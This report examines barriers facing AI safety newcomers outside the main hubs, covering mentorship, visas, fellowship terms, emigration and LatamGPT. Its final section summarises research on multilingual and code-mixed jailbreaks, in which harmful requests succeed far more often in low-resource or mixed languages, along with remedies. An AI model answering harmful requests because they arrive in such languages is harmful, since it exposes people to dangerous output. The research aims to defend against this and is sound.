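An editor who came to AI safety after fifteen years in Russian-language media has argued that mid-career people from outside the English-speaking world face several obstacles at once. Most ways into the field suit someone young, academic, fluent in English and free to move. A mid-career applicant may lack money, free time, recognised credentials, contacts and knowledge of the field's unwritten rules, so a programme that removes one of these obstacles still leaves the others.

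Dilnoza, an invented example, is 41, manages databases for a bank in Tashkent, has two children and works in Russian and Uzbek. A computing grant does not help her, because she has no free evenings. A stipend would give her time, but, like Trang, she has no research referees to name in her application. If a mentor takes her on anyway, their weekly calls are in English, and she hesitates to object when she thinks the mentor is wrong. A trial that gave people like Dilnoza only one kind of help would probably find little effect, even if every obstacle was real. This could partly explain why there is so little evidence that computing or training alone makes a difference.

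The editor thinks credentials are among the more manageable obstacles, because public work can partly make up for an unfamiliar degree or employer. Dilnoza could publish a small benchmark with its code, an explanation of the risk it tests and an account of where it fails. Programmes could help applicants with unfamiliar norms, with little effort, by publishing examples of good applications and explaining how researchers in the field usually express doubt. Otherwise, a reader used to explicit statements of uncertainty may mistake a different style of argument for weak reasoning.

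Language is a harder barrier, because AI tools can correct a non-native speaker's English but using them can arouse suspicion. One data scientist whose first language is not English used Claude to help edit a first post for a forum that many AI safety researchers read, partly because some sentences did not come out right in English. A moderator replied that the post was close to breaking the forum's rules on AI-written text. Such rules protect readers from a flood of machine-written posts, but they burden non-native speakers more. Asking a friend to read the draft would avoid the problem, though many newcomers have no friend who knows the field.

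Individuals can do little about lost income, family duties or a lack of contacts. The editor considers the lack of contacts the hardest, because so many opportunities come through informal introductions near the hubs. A conference livestream leaves out the conversations in the corridor. Kairos runs SPAR remotely, but experience has led it to a similar view. It says short in-person workshops are the best way it knows to move people who have already heard of AI safety into full-time work. Kairos runs such workshops and is expanding them, so it is not a neutral judge.

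The editor mainly proposes paid, part-time work with a clearly defined result. An organisation might pay Dilnoza $400 to translate an evaluation into Uzbek and report which questions no longer make sense. The editor argues that funders can justify spending limited money on unproven people this way, because they would be paying for work they can inspect and could use the result to decide whether to offer the person more. A bigger difficulty is finding people to define the task and check the result, since those who can do that well are already in short supply.

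The argument rests on one person's experience, as the editor acknowledges. It may also overstate how tightly the obstacles interlock, since removing one sometimes weakens others. A good mentor, for example, can provide feedback, a reference and introductions, and explain the norms. A programme could test the idea by randomly assigning some participants to receive computing alone and others to receive computing, a mentor and part-time pay. If the obstacles interlock, the full package should help more than the sum of its parts' separate effects.

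### The same shortages in Australia and New Zealand

A survey of people in Australia and New Zealand helps separate the effects of distance from those of low income. Of the 37 respondents, 17 worked in AI safety and 20 hoped to. They rated fifteen obstacles on a scale up to 5, which must have started at zero because the lowest average in the technical group was 0.75. The table shows six of them.

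| Obstacle | All 37 | 21 in technical work | 13 in governance and policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of local, well-paying jobs | 3.11 | 2.81 | 3.46 |
| Lack of mentorship | 3.03 | 3.30 | 2.62 |
| Confusion about how much more to learn | 2.72 | 2.55 | 3.08 |
| Financial limitations | 2.24 | 1.90 | 2.92 |
| Lack of good feedback | 2.08 | 2.50 | 1.23 |
| Difficulty finding career advice | 1.75 | 1.65 | 1.77 |

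The columns for technical work and governance include people who hoped to enter those areas. The other three respondents chose movement building.

Lack of local jobs and lack of mentors were the top two obstacles overall in the survey, which covered two rich countries where most people speak English. Higher incomes and fluent English would therefore not be enough to remove these obstacles in LMICs. Distance from the hubs is a likely cause of the lack of local jobs. It is a less certain cause of the lack of mentors, because the survey had no comparison group in London or Berkeley, and mentors seem to be scarce everywhere, judging by the number of applications to SPAR.

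Money mattered less to the technical group, who ranked financial limitations twelfth of fifteen obstacles. It would probably rank higher in Vietnam or India, where the $150 evaluation costs between a fifth and two fifths of assumed monthly pay. The survey did not list visas or English as obstacles, so it cannot show how much they add to the difficulty elsewhere.

The 37 respondents were not a random sample, and people who had already given up were probably less likely to answer. With so few answers, an average could easily be off by about 0.4 in either direction, so the order of the first two obstacles is not meaningful. The gap between mentorship at 3.03 and career advice at 1.75 is much more likely to be real. Respondents could find advice more easily than they could find somebody to work with.

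If distance is part of the problem, some of the same solutions can help people in both richer and poorer countries. Sydney is only three or four hours ahead of Da Nang, so an online research group could meet at a reasonable hour in both cities. An experienced researcher in Sydney could then mentor Trang alongside Australians who also lack a mentor.

### How this stage fails

Some people keep taking courses and never start a project. Another course is free, has a clear timetable and never ends in rejection, so taking one can feel like progress long after courses have stopped being useful. BlueDot's course and sprint take 55 hours and lead to a published write-up. Someone who has spent 150 hours on introductory courses and still has no work that others can inspect should probably start a project, however small.

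Others start a project but get no useful feedback. Trang's probe might tell high-stakes conversations from ordinary ones with 95% accuracy, but if the high-stakes conversations in her data are also longer, it may only be detecting length. An experienced researcher would probably suggest a quick check, such as seeing how well length alone predicts the answer. Without that advice, Trang could spend months building on a meaningless result. This may be one reason technical respondents in Australia and New Zealand rated the lack of feedback at 2.50, twice as high as governance respondents did. A warning sign is that the research question has not changed since the first week and nobody with research experience has criticised it.

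The third failure is a finished project that nobody reads. The post gets no substantive comments, nobody reuses the code, and none of the learner's referees could explain what the project found. Unread projects may become more common as AI tools make research easier to produce. BlueDot has a blog post on why participants should "vibe-code" their sprint projects, or let an AI model write most of the code. That saves a lot of time for someone with ten hours a week, but it also lets many more people produce a respectable-looking project. Kairos reports that many of SPAR's additional applications are of lower quality, although the number of good ones has also risen.

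Feedback is easier to get on a project that already has a likely reader. The maintainers of the TransformerLens library, for example, have to review a fix before they accept it. Someone who reproduces a paper can send its authors a short note about any results that differ. Marais doubts that the common advice to write in public suits everyone, and a hiring manager who replied agreed that applicants should instead show they can do the job they want. For a researcher, that still includes a clear write-up, which needs at least one reader who can judge it.

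A first-time mentor may not notice that a mentee in another country has been stuck for weeks, particularly if the mentee is too polite to say so. Kairos plans to follow up more closely with mentees in SPAR and to hire research managers who will support less experienced mentors.

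## Getting visas and permission to work

Trang could take a course, run her experiment and meet a mentor online without leaving Da Nang. To join a fellowship in Berkeley or London, she needs permission to enter the country and, in most cases, to do paid research there. The rules depend on what she is coming to do, how long she will stay and which passport she holds. With the same offer, a Canadian has fewer steps to complete, and a Nigerian may not be able to go at all.

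### Which visa for which purpose

A visitor visa allows short stays for purposes such as a conference, meetings or a job interview, but not ordinary employment. Citizens of most rich countries can visit the United States or the UK without one. They fill in an online form instead and often get an answer within days.

Fellowships last for months and pay a stipend, so foreign fellows usually need an exchange visa. In the United States this is the J-1, and the nearest British equivalent is the Government Authorised Exchange route. Both require a government-approved sponsor, which may not be the organisation running the fellowship.

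For a permanent job, the employer normally sponsors a work visa. Talent visas are for people with an unusually strong record, and they give the holder or the employer more freedom.

| Purpose | United States | United Kingdom | Who has to support the application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference | B-1 visitor visa | Standard Visitor visa | Nobody, though an invitation letter helps |
| Fellowship of a few months | J-1 | Government Authorised Exchange | An approved sponsor |
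| Job | H-1B | Skilled Worker visa | The employer |
| Job, for someone with a strong record | O-1 | Global Talent visa | An employer or agent (US), usually an endorsing body (UK) |

The O-1 has no annual limit or lottery. A scientist usually qualifies by meeting at least three of eight criteria, which include prizes, press coverage, published articles, original contributions of major significance and work as a judge of other people's research. Trang's probe and its write-up would do little to meet these criteria, but after a good fellowship she might have a conference paper and some reviewing experience, which would help.

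The UK's Global Talent visa is open to both established leaders and people who show promise, and its holders can change jobs without a sponsor's approval. But applicants need evidence that satisfies experts in their field, and the fee and health surcharge for a stay of several years come to thousands of pounds. Talent visas therefore suit people who have completed a fellowship better than people trying to get into one.

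Foreign students at American universities have another option, because an F-1 student visa can include permission for practical training during or after the degree. An Indian master's student in Pittsburgh may therefore be able to join a Berkeley fellowship without a new visa, while an equally good student in Hyderabad needs a J-1.

### What the main fellowships offer

The terms of four well-known fellowships differ considerably. The table draws on MATS's *Frequently asked questions*; *Astra Fellowship* by Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley; the winter 2027 call from LASR Labs, which runs a research programme in London; and a job posting by Anthropic (2026).

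| Fellowship | Place | Pay | Help with visas | Remote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, 19 January to 10 April 2027 | Berkeley or London | $19,200 for 12 weeks, plus housing and travel | J-1 for Berkeley, none for London | Case by case |
| Astra, five months | Berkeley | $8,400 a month | "Support and guidance" | Rarely |
| LASR Labs, 11 January to 9 April 2027 | London | £15,000 for 13 weeks, plus flights and food | Government Authorised Exchange | No |
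| Anthropic Fellows, four months | Berkeley, London or remote | $3,850, £2,310 or C$4,300 a week | None | Only within the US, the UK or Canada |

MATS accepts all nationalities and estimates that roughly half of its fellows are international, though that half includes people from Britain and Canada. For its summer 2027 round, which runs from 1 June to 20 August, it will pay for the J-1 visa, travel and housing. Applications open on 17 December.

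MATS sometimes lets exceptionally strong candidates with other responsibilities take part for 20 hours a week. J-1 visa holders must take part full-time, so Dilnoza, the database manager in Tashkent, could only do the part-time option remotely or from the UK.

If a fellow has trouble getting a US visa, MATS can probably offer a desk in London instead. A year earlier, the listing *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow* also described London as a fallback. But MATS does not support visas for London, so this mainly helps people who already have permission to work in the UK. If a US consulate turned Trang down in December, she would have a few weeks to arrange her own UK visa.

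LASR Labs is a better choice for someone who needs a British visa, because it supports applications under the Government Authorised Exchange route. It has also raised its payment for living expenses from £11,000 in its summer 2026 round to £15,000. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, has also sponsored visas for its three-month summer fellowship in London. According to Opportunities for Everyone's *Applications are now open for the fully funded GovAI Summer Fellowship 2026*, fellows who need a visa must spend part of the wait for it in the country where they apply, so they could not attend a conference abroad during that time.

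Astra pays $8,400 a month, or $42,000 over five months. According to the directory Granted AI, Astra supports visas including the J-1 and F-1, and has a second site in London for fellows already based in the UK. Constellation also runs a *Visiting Fellowship* at its Berkeley centre for people who work full-time on AI safety. The fellowship covers housing but pays no stipend, and it can't be done remotely.

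Anthropic's fellowship pays the most, about $65,000 over four months at $3,850 a week, but has the strictest rule. Fellows must already have permission to work full-time in the United States, the UK or Canada, and must live there during the programme. Trang therefore cannot take part from Da Nang, even though the work mostly uses open models and public interfaces that she can access from there. The next round should start in January 2027, according to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026).

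The rule also excludes Trang from a possible route to a full-time job. In past rounds, between a quarter and a half of Anthropic's fellows received full-time job offers. Anthropic sponsors visas for full-time staff, though not for every role or candidate, and retains an immigration lawyer to help. So it might sponsor Trang if it hired her directly, but she cannot use the fellowship to show that she is worth hiring.

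### Who can enter the United States

Since 1 January 2026, the United States has fully or partly barred nationals of 39 countries. The American Institute of Physics guide *Visa and immigration policy* lists the countries as of late November. Twenty-six are in Africa, and nearly all are low- or middle-income. The ban has no end date.

Nationals of nineteen countries, including Iran, Sudan, Myanmar, Syria and Laos, are under a full US ban and cannot enter on any ordinary visa. NAFSA's *Presidential Proclamation Orders Travel Bans*, written about the first version of the ban in June 2025, explains that this includes H-1B and O-1 workers. An Iranian researcher with a strong publication record therefore cannot avoid the ban by applying for an O-1 talent visa.

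The other twenty countries, which include Nigeria, Senegal, Tanzania, Zambia, Côte d'Ivoire and Venezuela, are under a partial ban. It stops prospective immigrants, visitors, students and exchange visitors, but not H-1B or O-1 workers.

A machine-learning engineer in Lagos, for example, cannot get a visitor visa for a conference in San Diego, an F-1 for a PhD at Berkeley or a J-1 for MATS, but an American company could still sponsor her for an H-1B. The ban therefore leaves her a way to work in the US while keeping her from attending in person the American conferences, PhD programmes and fellowships that would prepare her for that work. Of the four fellowships in the table, only LASR Labs would help her get a visa she can use. She could also ask MATS for a remote place.

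The ban applies only to people who were outside the United States without a valid visa when it took effect, according to Sacred Heart University's *International Student Travel Alerts and Immigration Updates*, so a Nigerian who was already studying in Boston could stay. The government justifies the ban on security grounds, which include weak screening of travellers, visa overstays and governments that refuse to take back deportees, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Guide to Trump’s Travel Ban and Visa Pause, by Country*. None of these reasons concerns an individual researcher, and rights groups have condemned the ban.

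Courts have struck down some related measures. In June 2026, a federal judge threw out guidance for immigration officers to count nationality against applicants from the listed countries seeking to extend their stay or change their status. In August, another judge ended a freeze on immigrant visas for 75 countries. Neither ruling changed the entry ban, which is based on the president's broad power over who may enter.

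People from countries outside the ban still face rules that can change quickly. On 27 May 2025, the State Department stopped offering new interview appointments to students and exchange visitors while it prepared checks on their social media. It issued new guidance on 18 June, according to William & Mary's *Immigration Updates*. This three-week delay was short for someone starting a degree in September, but a fellow due in Berkeley on 1 June without an appointment would have missed the start.

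Caltech warned its students in January 2026 that US visas for several nationalities, including Cameroonians, had been limited since July 2025 to a single entry within three months. A Cameroonian fellow on such a visa who left Berkeley for a workshop in London would need a new one to return.

Length of stay has become another problem for people who plan to enter the field through an American PhD. In July 2026, the US government released a rule that admits most students and exchange visitors for up to four years at a time (The News International, *Trump tightens visa rules for students, exchange visitors and foreign journalists*, 2026). Previously, many could stay for as long as their studies lasted. A PhD in computer science often takes five or six years, so many students will have to apply for an extension before they finish.

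### From a fellowship to an American job

Most private employers compete for 85,000 new H-1B visas a year. They normally register candidates in March for jobs that begin in October, and a lottery decides who may apply. The next MATS round ends on 10 April 2027. If no employer has committed to Trang by about two months into the fellowship, she will miss the 2027 lottery and cannot start until October 2028.

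Universities and some nonprofit research organisations are exempt from the annual visa limit and can apply at any time, so a university lab is a more realistic first employer than a start-up for a researcher who needs a visa, even if it pays half as much.

Some J-1 holders must also spend two years in their home country before they can get an H-1B or permanent residence. Whether this applies depends mainly on who paid for the exchange and whether the holder's field is on a US list of skills that their country needs. It helps fellows to check before accepting, because the requirement may determine whether the fellowship can lead to an American job.

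In September 2025, President Trump added a $100,000 payment to new H-1B petitions. Immigration officials clarified a month later that it applied only to workers outside the United States. An employer would therefore have had to pay it for Trang in Da Nang, but not for a Vietnamese graduate of an American university still in the country.

Nobody currently has to make this payment. A federal court in Massachusetts ruled in June 2026 that it was an unlawful tax, according to AIP. The White House's *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2026) nevertheless extended it for another year. On 30 September, a judge in a different case blocked it again, and the government has suspended it while the litigation continues.

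The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has also proposed a replacement. *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) would add $103,265 to the existing fees for every petition that counts towards the annual limit. DHS argues that the money would help cover the cost of the whole immigration system. AIP expects legal challenges, because the law has so far tied such fees to the cost of processing applications.

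Unlike the original payment, the proposed fee would also cover people already in the United States. For a nonprofit that pays a junior researcher $120,000 a year and does not qualify for the exemption, it would raise the first-year cost by 86%. A large AI company could afford that for someone it badly wanted. Small organisations would probably stop sponsoring junior researchers, and even a suspended fee makes it hard for them to promise sponsorship.

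### Refusals, and who gets to conferences

US law presumes that a person applying for a visitor, student or exchange visa intends to stay for good. The applicant has to persuade a consular officer otherwise, usually in an interview lasting a few minutes. A steady job, a family and property at home all help. Many would-be researchers are young and between jobs, so they have little of this evidence.

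The State Department publishes refusal rates by nationality, but only for visitor visas. It divides final refusals by final refusals plus visas issued, and counts anyone who is refused at first but approved later as an approval. Suppose consulates refuse 400 people, approve 100 of them later in the year, and issue 700 visas in total. The official rate is 300 out of 1,000, or 30%.

In the year to September 2024, the visa refusal rate was nearly half for Nigerians and roughly one in six for Indians. These figures cover tourists and people visiting relatives as well as researchers, so they don't reliably predict any one applicant's chances. They also leave out people who never apply because they expect a refusal. The fee is non-refundable, so at a refusal rate of one half, two people pay for every visa issued. The partial ban has since made the old rate almost irrelevant for Nigerians.

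Researchers travelling to conferences have had the same problem in other countries. When the machine-learning conference NeurIPS met in Montreal in 2018, Canada refused visas to dozens of people who planned to attend the workshop of Black in AI, a network of Black researchers. It refused more than a dozen before the 2019 meeting in Vancouver. Many of those refused had invitations and funding, but officials often doubted that they would go home afterwards.

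Missing a conference matters more for a newcomer than for an established professor in London, who can skip a year without much loss. The talks are usually online within weeks, but Trang has no research referees, and a poster session is one of the few places where a senior researcher might spend twenty minutes on her work and remember her name.

Organisers have responded by moving some meetings. The ICLR conference was planned for Addis Ababa in 2020 but went online because of the pandemic. It was first held in Africa in 2023, in Kigali, and was held in Rio de Janeiro in 2026. NeurIPS added a second site in Mexico City in 2025, partly because US visas are difficult to get. Moving a conference changes who needs a visa, but some people will still need one. Kigali is easy for a Kenyan to reach, but a Peruvian may find the flight there harder to manage than a US visa. A second site also has fewer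 of the senior people newcomers hope to meet, unless organisers pay some of them to go.

### One offer, two passports

Suppose that MATS makes two offers on 10 November 2026 for the round that begins in Berkeley on 19 January. One goes to Trang and the other to Megan, an invented software developer in Toronto. Both need J-1 status and a certificate from the sponsor. Canadians do not also need a visa, so Megan can travel and show her certificate at the airport. This exemption is unusual. Germans, for example, can visit California without a visa but need one for a J-1 programme.

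If the certificate takes three weeks, both women have it on 1 December. Megan has seven weeks to spare. Trang has to book a visa interview in Ho Chi Minh City or Hanoi, since Da Nang has no US consulate. If she waits three weeks for the interview and another week for her passport to come back, she has her visa on 29 December. If the interview wait is six weeks, she gets her passport back on 19 January, the day the programme starts in the US.

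Trang's job makes the timing worse, because an employee with a permanent contract in Vietnam normally has to give 45 days' notice. She would have to resign by 5 December, more than two weeks before the interview. If the officer then refuses her a visa, she will have lost both the fellowship and her salary. Resigning may also make a refusal more likely, because a job to return to is some of the best evidence that she will go home. Unpaid leave would solve both problems if her employer agrees.

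The next table shows what Trang and Megan would each spend before the first stipend payment, assuming it arrives two weeks into the programme. The government fees are recent, and the other amounts are assumed round figures. Trang earns the $700 a month assumed earlier, and Megan earns $5,000.

| | Trang | Megan |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange visitor registration fee | $220 | $220 |
| Visa application fee | $185 | $0 |
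| Trip to the interview | $150 | $0 |
| Flights | $1,200 | $400 |
| Food and transport in the first two weeks | $200 | $200 |
| Total | $1,955 | $820 |
| Total as a share of one month's pay | 279% | 16% |

A $250 "visa integrity fee" that Congress approved in 2025 would come on top for Trang and not for Megan.

MATS covers flights and the J-1, so neither should end up paying most of this. But Trang may have to pay first and claim the money back. She would then need almost three months' pay in cash, and a bank in Da Nang may not lend it to someone who has just resigned. If MATS buys the ticket and pays both government fees directly, she needs $350, or half a month's pay.

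Proof of funds is a small problem for the J-1, because the stipend and free housing show that a fellow can live in Berkeley without other work. In Britain, applicants under the Government Authorised Exchange route normally have to show savings of £1,270, held for at least 28 days, unless the sponsor certifies that it will support them. That is about $1,700, or well over two months of Trang's pay, and money she borrows the week before applying will not count.

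London also costs more on arrival if a programme leaves fellows to find their own rooms. For a room at £1,000 a month, a landlord can ask for the first month's rent and a deposit of up to five weeks' rent, about £2,150 in total. The £15,000 stipend is more than Trang earns in two years at home, but she would need four months' pay to cover these costs before receiving it. A programme could solve this by paying her £2,500 of the stipend before she flies. It might lose the money if she never arrived, but for most programmes that risk is small compared with the loss from an empty place.

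### Why some employers will not sponsor, and what helps

Anthropic does not explain why it cannot sponsor visas for fellows, but the reasons are probably practical. A company has to find or become an approved sponsor, prepare documents for each person and take responsibility for following the rules. This is a small burden for an employee who stays four years, but for a fellow who stays four months, the paperwork can take nearly as long as the placement. If the visa is late, the mentor has nobody to supervise. Employing people in countries where a company has no office also raises questions of tax and labour law, which may be why Anthropic limits remote fellows to three countries.

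Sponsorship is possible despite these real difficulties. MATS and LASR Labs have far less money than Anthropic and still help fellows get visas for stays of about three months. The stronger argument for Anthropic's rule is that the company has plenty of excellent applicants who need no visa, so it loses little by turning the others away. The rule harms the applicants it excludes, and it also harms the field if some of them would have done better work than the people accepted instead.

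Legal help is most useful to applicants who are taking a job. A lawyer can tell Trang whether her record supports an O-1, gather the evidence and check whether the two-year rule applies to her, but cannot get Ngozi a J-1 while the partial ban lasts. Constellation offers "guidance", which may mean anything from a full legal service to a page of links. Applicants should ask who files the papers, who pays and what happens to their place if the visa is late.

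Earlier decisions would help applicants who need visas as much as money would. LASR Labs sends its offers in November for a start on 11 January, which leaves six to ten weeks to get a visa. A programme could ask about visas on the application form, as it already does about education, and decide first on the people who need one. If that is too hard to organise, it can let them start late. MATS may allow fellows to arrive late or leave early, so Trang might keep her place there even if her passport came back on 19 January.

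Fellows who take part remotely don't need a visa. MATS leaves the decision largely to mentors, many of whom are open to remote work, but it encourages fellows to come in person because they learn so much from the people around them. A remote fellow would still meet the mentor weekly and could use the same computing budget. Trang would mostly miss out on contact with other researchers, which is also what she most lacks at home.

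Attending part of a fellowship in person may be enough to make up for that. After its twelve-week programme, MATS offers a six- or twelve-month extension with a stipend and money for housing and computing. About 80% of recent applicants for the extension were accepted. Fellows can spend it in Berkeley, London or Washington, or work remotely if their mentor agrees. Trang could use one short visa to meet her mentor and the rest of the cohort, then do most of the research from Da Nang.

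## Deciding whether to move abroad and what to work on

Someone with an offer from Berkeley and a visa still has to decide whether to go. A Brazilian researcher who mapped AI safety work in Latin America in 2026 found people taking three approaches. Some join established labs, fellowships and think tanks in rich countries. Others build separate capacity at home, with their own models and computing. A few adapt methods from rich countries to local problems and share the results with the rest of the field. The researcher favours this third approach and calls it *antropofagia*, or cultural cannibalism, a term from the Brazilian modernists of the 1920s, who proposed digesting foreign influences into something of their own.

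People can move abroad and still work on regional problems, and they can change course later. A fellow in Berkeley can study how models respond to harmful requests in Hindi, and a researcher can spend five years in London before starting a lab in Bogotá.

### Joining the institutions of the North

Most of what a new researcher needs is in the hubs. The map shows no university group in Latin America focused mainly on technical AI safety. Supervisors for AI in general are less scarce. TeleSemana's *ILIA 2026* (2026), a report on a regional AI index, reports AI doctorates in 14 of 20 countries. A student in Lima could therefore do a PhD in machine learning in the region, but would probably need a supervisor abroad for a thesis on overseeing advanced models. A researcher at a company that trains such models can also help change how the next one behaves, while an outsider has to persuade someone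 inside. Pay is also much better in the hubs, even during a fellowship.

Research on mathematicians gives some idea of how much place matters. The International Mathematical Olympiad scores talented teenagers before their careers begin, so economists can compare the later careers of people with similar ability. According to the IMF (2021), participants born in low-income countries produce 34% fewer mathematics publications and receive 56% fewer citations than equally talented participants from high-income countries.

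*Why U.S. Immigration Matters for the Global Advancement of Science* (Agarwal, Gaulé and Smith, 2021) found that olympiad medallists who moved to the United States were up to six times more productive than those who moved to other countries. The paper's abstract compares two groups of migrants, although ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2021) described the comparison as one with people who stay home. People who get into a leading American department may also differ from other migrants in ways that an olympiad score at 17 does not capture. The 34% gap is a better guide for someone in an LMIC, because it compares people by where they were born rather than by whether they chose to leave.

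Many people who stay in their home countries would rather move abroad. The Cato Institute's *Why U.S. Immigration Barriers Matter for the Global Advancement of Science* reports that 66% of olympiad participants from developing countries dream of studying in the United States, but only 25% do so. It estimates that funding such students could raise the scientific output of future cohorts by 42% worldwide.

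Moving abroad helps less in policy work than in technical research. In January 2026, lamparita asked in *Working in AI safety policy from a third world country* whether a Latin American would have to migrate to the US to make a big impact, and noted that many influential posts require US citizenship. A visa is not enough for those posts, whereas most employers of technical researchers require only permission to work.

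### What emigration does to the people who stay

Emigration can deprive a country of the people who would have taught the next generation. *Brain drain or brain gain?* (Batista, Han and colleagues, 2025) puts emigration rates at 10 to 50% for highly skilled people from many poorer and smaller countries. But the review also found gains for the countries they leave. The chance to migrate can increase the number of educated workers in a country, and migrants send back money and knowledge (University of Michigan, *Brain drain or brain gain?*, 2025).

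Recruitment from abroad can leave a country with more nurses. Suppose 1,000 people a year train as nurses. Hospitals abroad begin to recruit, so 1,600 people train and 400 of them leave. The country now gains 1,200 nurses a year instead of 1,000. This happens only if nursing schools can expand and enough teachers stay. AI safety in most LMICs does not meet those conditions. If three people in a city can supervise a research project and two of them leave, more interest among students will not replace them for years.

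Emigration has both hindered and helped AI safety work in Colombia. *Running the Bogotá hub* reports that the country's top technical talent in AI safety is scarce and "mostly lives abroad". At the hackathon, the strongest technical mentors were available only online, and technical teams wanted more help in person. But a Colombian research engineer at OpenAI gave the closing talk remotely, and other mentors joined from Europe. Emigrants like these can offer experience they might never have gained in Bogotá. If Lívia, the Brazilian researcher in Berkeley, spent two hours a week with a student in Recife, she would give that student as much time as some SPAR mentors give, but she could not run the weekly meeting where the student finds collaborators.

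Some people who leave end up working on AI capabilities, meaning research that makes AI systems more powerful. A Brazilian who ran a talent programme wrote in 2023 of meeting people who had accepted the arguments for AI safety, left an LMIC for a fellowship and then taken capabilities jobs. These are anecdotes, and nobody seems to have counted how many people do this. Safety and capabilities work are also hard to separate, since interpretability research can help a company build stronger models. But migrants have less freedom to be selective about jobs. If Trang's fellowship ended without a safety job, and her visa and her parents' rent both depended on her finding an employer, she would struggle to turn down a well-paid capabilities post. Having a few months' savings would help her more than having resolved, before she left Da Nang, to refuse such work.

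Researchers who move abroad can also return. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a member of Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, argues that people at organisations such as METR and Redwood could have more impact by founding or joining organisations that bring others into the field, because someone who brings in three equally good researchers adds more than they could through their own research. The writer's team funds this kind of work, so it has reason to favour it. The argument also applies mainly to people who already have experience, so it is a better reason to return from abroad than to never leave.

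### Building separate capacity: LatamGPT

People who build their own institutions argue that a region cannot shape technology it does not own. If every hospital and school in Peru rents its AI from California, Peruvians have little say over what the models learn or how long they stay available. The clearest attempt to change this in Latin America is LatamGPT, an open language model that Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) presented in February 2026. *LatamGPT Navigates the Gap Between Regional Aspiration and Market Realities* (Rivero, 2026) reports that the project has more than 200 collaborators from 15 countries.

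The developers started with Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. They continued its training on about 300 billion tokens of text, much of it from the region, and then fine-tuned it on examples of instructions and conversation. They released the weights on 1 June.

Rivero thinks the project's main value is in training people, since it has already given hundreds of technologists and data scientists practical experience. CENIA's director, Álvaro Soto, says Latin American academics are usually in the position of someone who wants to study magnetic resonance imaging without a scanner. Practical experience matters for safety research too, because someone who has helped train a 70-billion-parameter model knows things about data and fine-tuning that someone who only queries a finished model will not learn.

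Funding is LatamGPT's obvious weakness. According to Rivero, CENIA allocated about $300,000 and a regional development bank committed another $250,000, while the University of Tarapacá in northern Chile spent $10 million on a supercomputing centre. In October, TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026) reported that Microsoft would give the project $250,000 in cloud credits until February 2027, and that LatamGPT already ran on Microsoft's cloud. The project is meant to make the region more independent, but it relies on one American company for its starting model and another for its servers. Brazil has about nine tenths of Latin America's AI computing capacity, according to the regional index, and Germany has 29 times as much as Brazil.

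Governments can also lose interest. Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* argues that Latin America's AI sovereignty depends on the political will to keep investing. Rivero recalls a South American fibre-optic network that governments announced in 2009 and never built.

CENIA released the model without benchmark results, so a language-model researcher ran some tests in Spanish and published them as *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn’t)*. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The Llama column shows results for Meta's chat version of the model CENIA started from.

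| Test | LatamGPT | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin American culture (CHOCLO) | 39.5 | 37.6 | 31.3 | 27.1 |
| Latin American culture (Trueque) | 54.2 | 51.6 | 67.0 | 46.0 |
| Academic knowledge and reasoning | 45.8 | 61.5 | 82.9 | 77.8 |
| School mathematics | 78.8 | 88.8 | 90.8 | 86.8 |

LatamGPT beats Meta's version by two or three points on regional culture but trails it by 16 on academic questions. The tester suspects catastrophic forgetting, where a model loses old abilities as it learns new material, but can't confirm this without the intermediate weights. CENIA also created CHOCLO, the only test LatamGPT wins outright. The tester wonders whether the region needs its own model, or whether its data and tests, which can improve any model, will be the more lasting contribution.

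Safety has received even less attention. The map found no systematic safety evaluation of LatamGPT, no test for dangerous capabilities and no red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). A copy of the model card on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, contains no safety results either. In it, the developers make anyone who uses the model in a product responsible for filters and evaluations.

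Such tests matter because CENIA started from the base version of Llama, which lacks the safety training Meta gives its chat version. How readily LatamGPT refuses harmful requests therefore depends largely on CENIA's own fine-tuning, which the card describes as aimed at instruction following, conversation and usefulness.

A newcomer could compare the two chat models on the same harmful requests. Models of this size need at least two data-centre GPUs, and renting two for 20 hours would cost $120, assuming $3 an hour each. The result might not have many readers, since the model's Hugging Face page, *LatamGPT*, showed only 891 downloads in mid-2026. But CENIA and Microsoft plan case studies in education, health and public services, so it would be useful to have the results before those begin.

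### Reworking Northern methods: safety in other languages

Multilingual safety is the map author's main example of reworking. A language model learns languages from a vast amount of text, but learns to refuse harmful requests mostly in a later, much smaller stage of training. In that stage, developers show it dangerous requests and the responses they want, largely in English and a few other languages, and the model learns to connect certain patterns with refusing.

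A request in Bengali or Swahili may trigger those patterns only weakly. Little text in these "low-resource" languages is available for training, but the model may still have seen enough Bengali to understand the request and answer it. A model is dangerous when it understands a language better than it has learned to refuse harmful requests in it.

Many people also mix languages within a sentence, as Hindi speakers often do with English. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026) brings together studies of this and related problems. In one study, harmful requests succeeded about 9% of the time in English and about 69% of the time when rephrased in mixed language. In some Arabic and Hindi cases, the rate exceeded 90%. Inside the models, the researchers found that attention had shifted away from words such as "violence" and towards harmless fragments of the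 sentence.

XThreatBench is a set of 3,150 harmful and borderline requests in ten languages. Open models such as Llama and Qwen gave far more unsafe answers in low-resource languages. English-only training and filters that first translate the request often failed to prevent this. Factual corrections made in English also often did not carry over to Hindi, Tamil or Kannada.

Some of the remedies are within a small lab's budget. One method adjusts about 3% of a model's parameters and improved safety in all ten languages without harming general ability. Another detects and corrects the shift in attention, which recovered about 80% of the safety lost to language mixing. On the average figures, that recovery would cut the success rate from 69% to about 21%, which is still more than twice the English rate.

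Banerjee and his co-authors summarise their own 2025 studies, which tested open models of that time. The strongest models of late 2026 may refuse mixed-language requests much more reliably. Anyone with a small budget who speaks such a mixture well could test whether they do.

### MiJaBench

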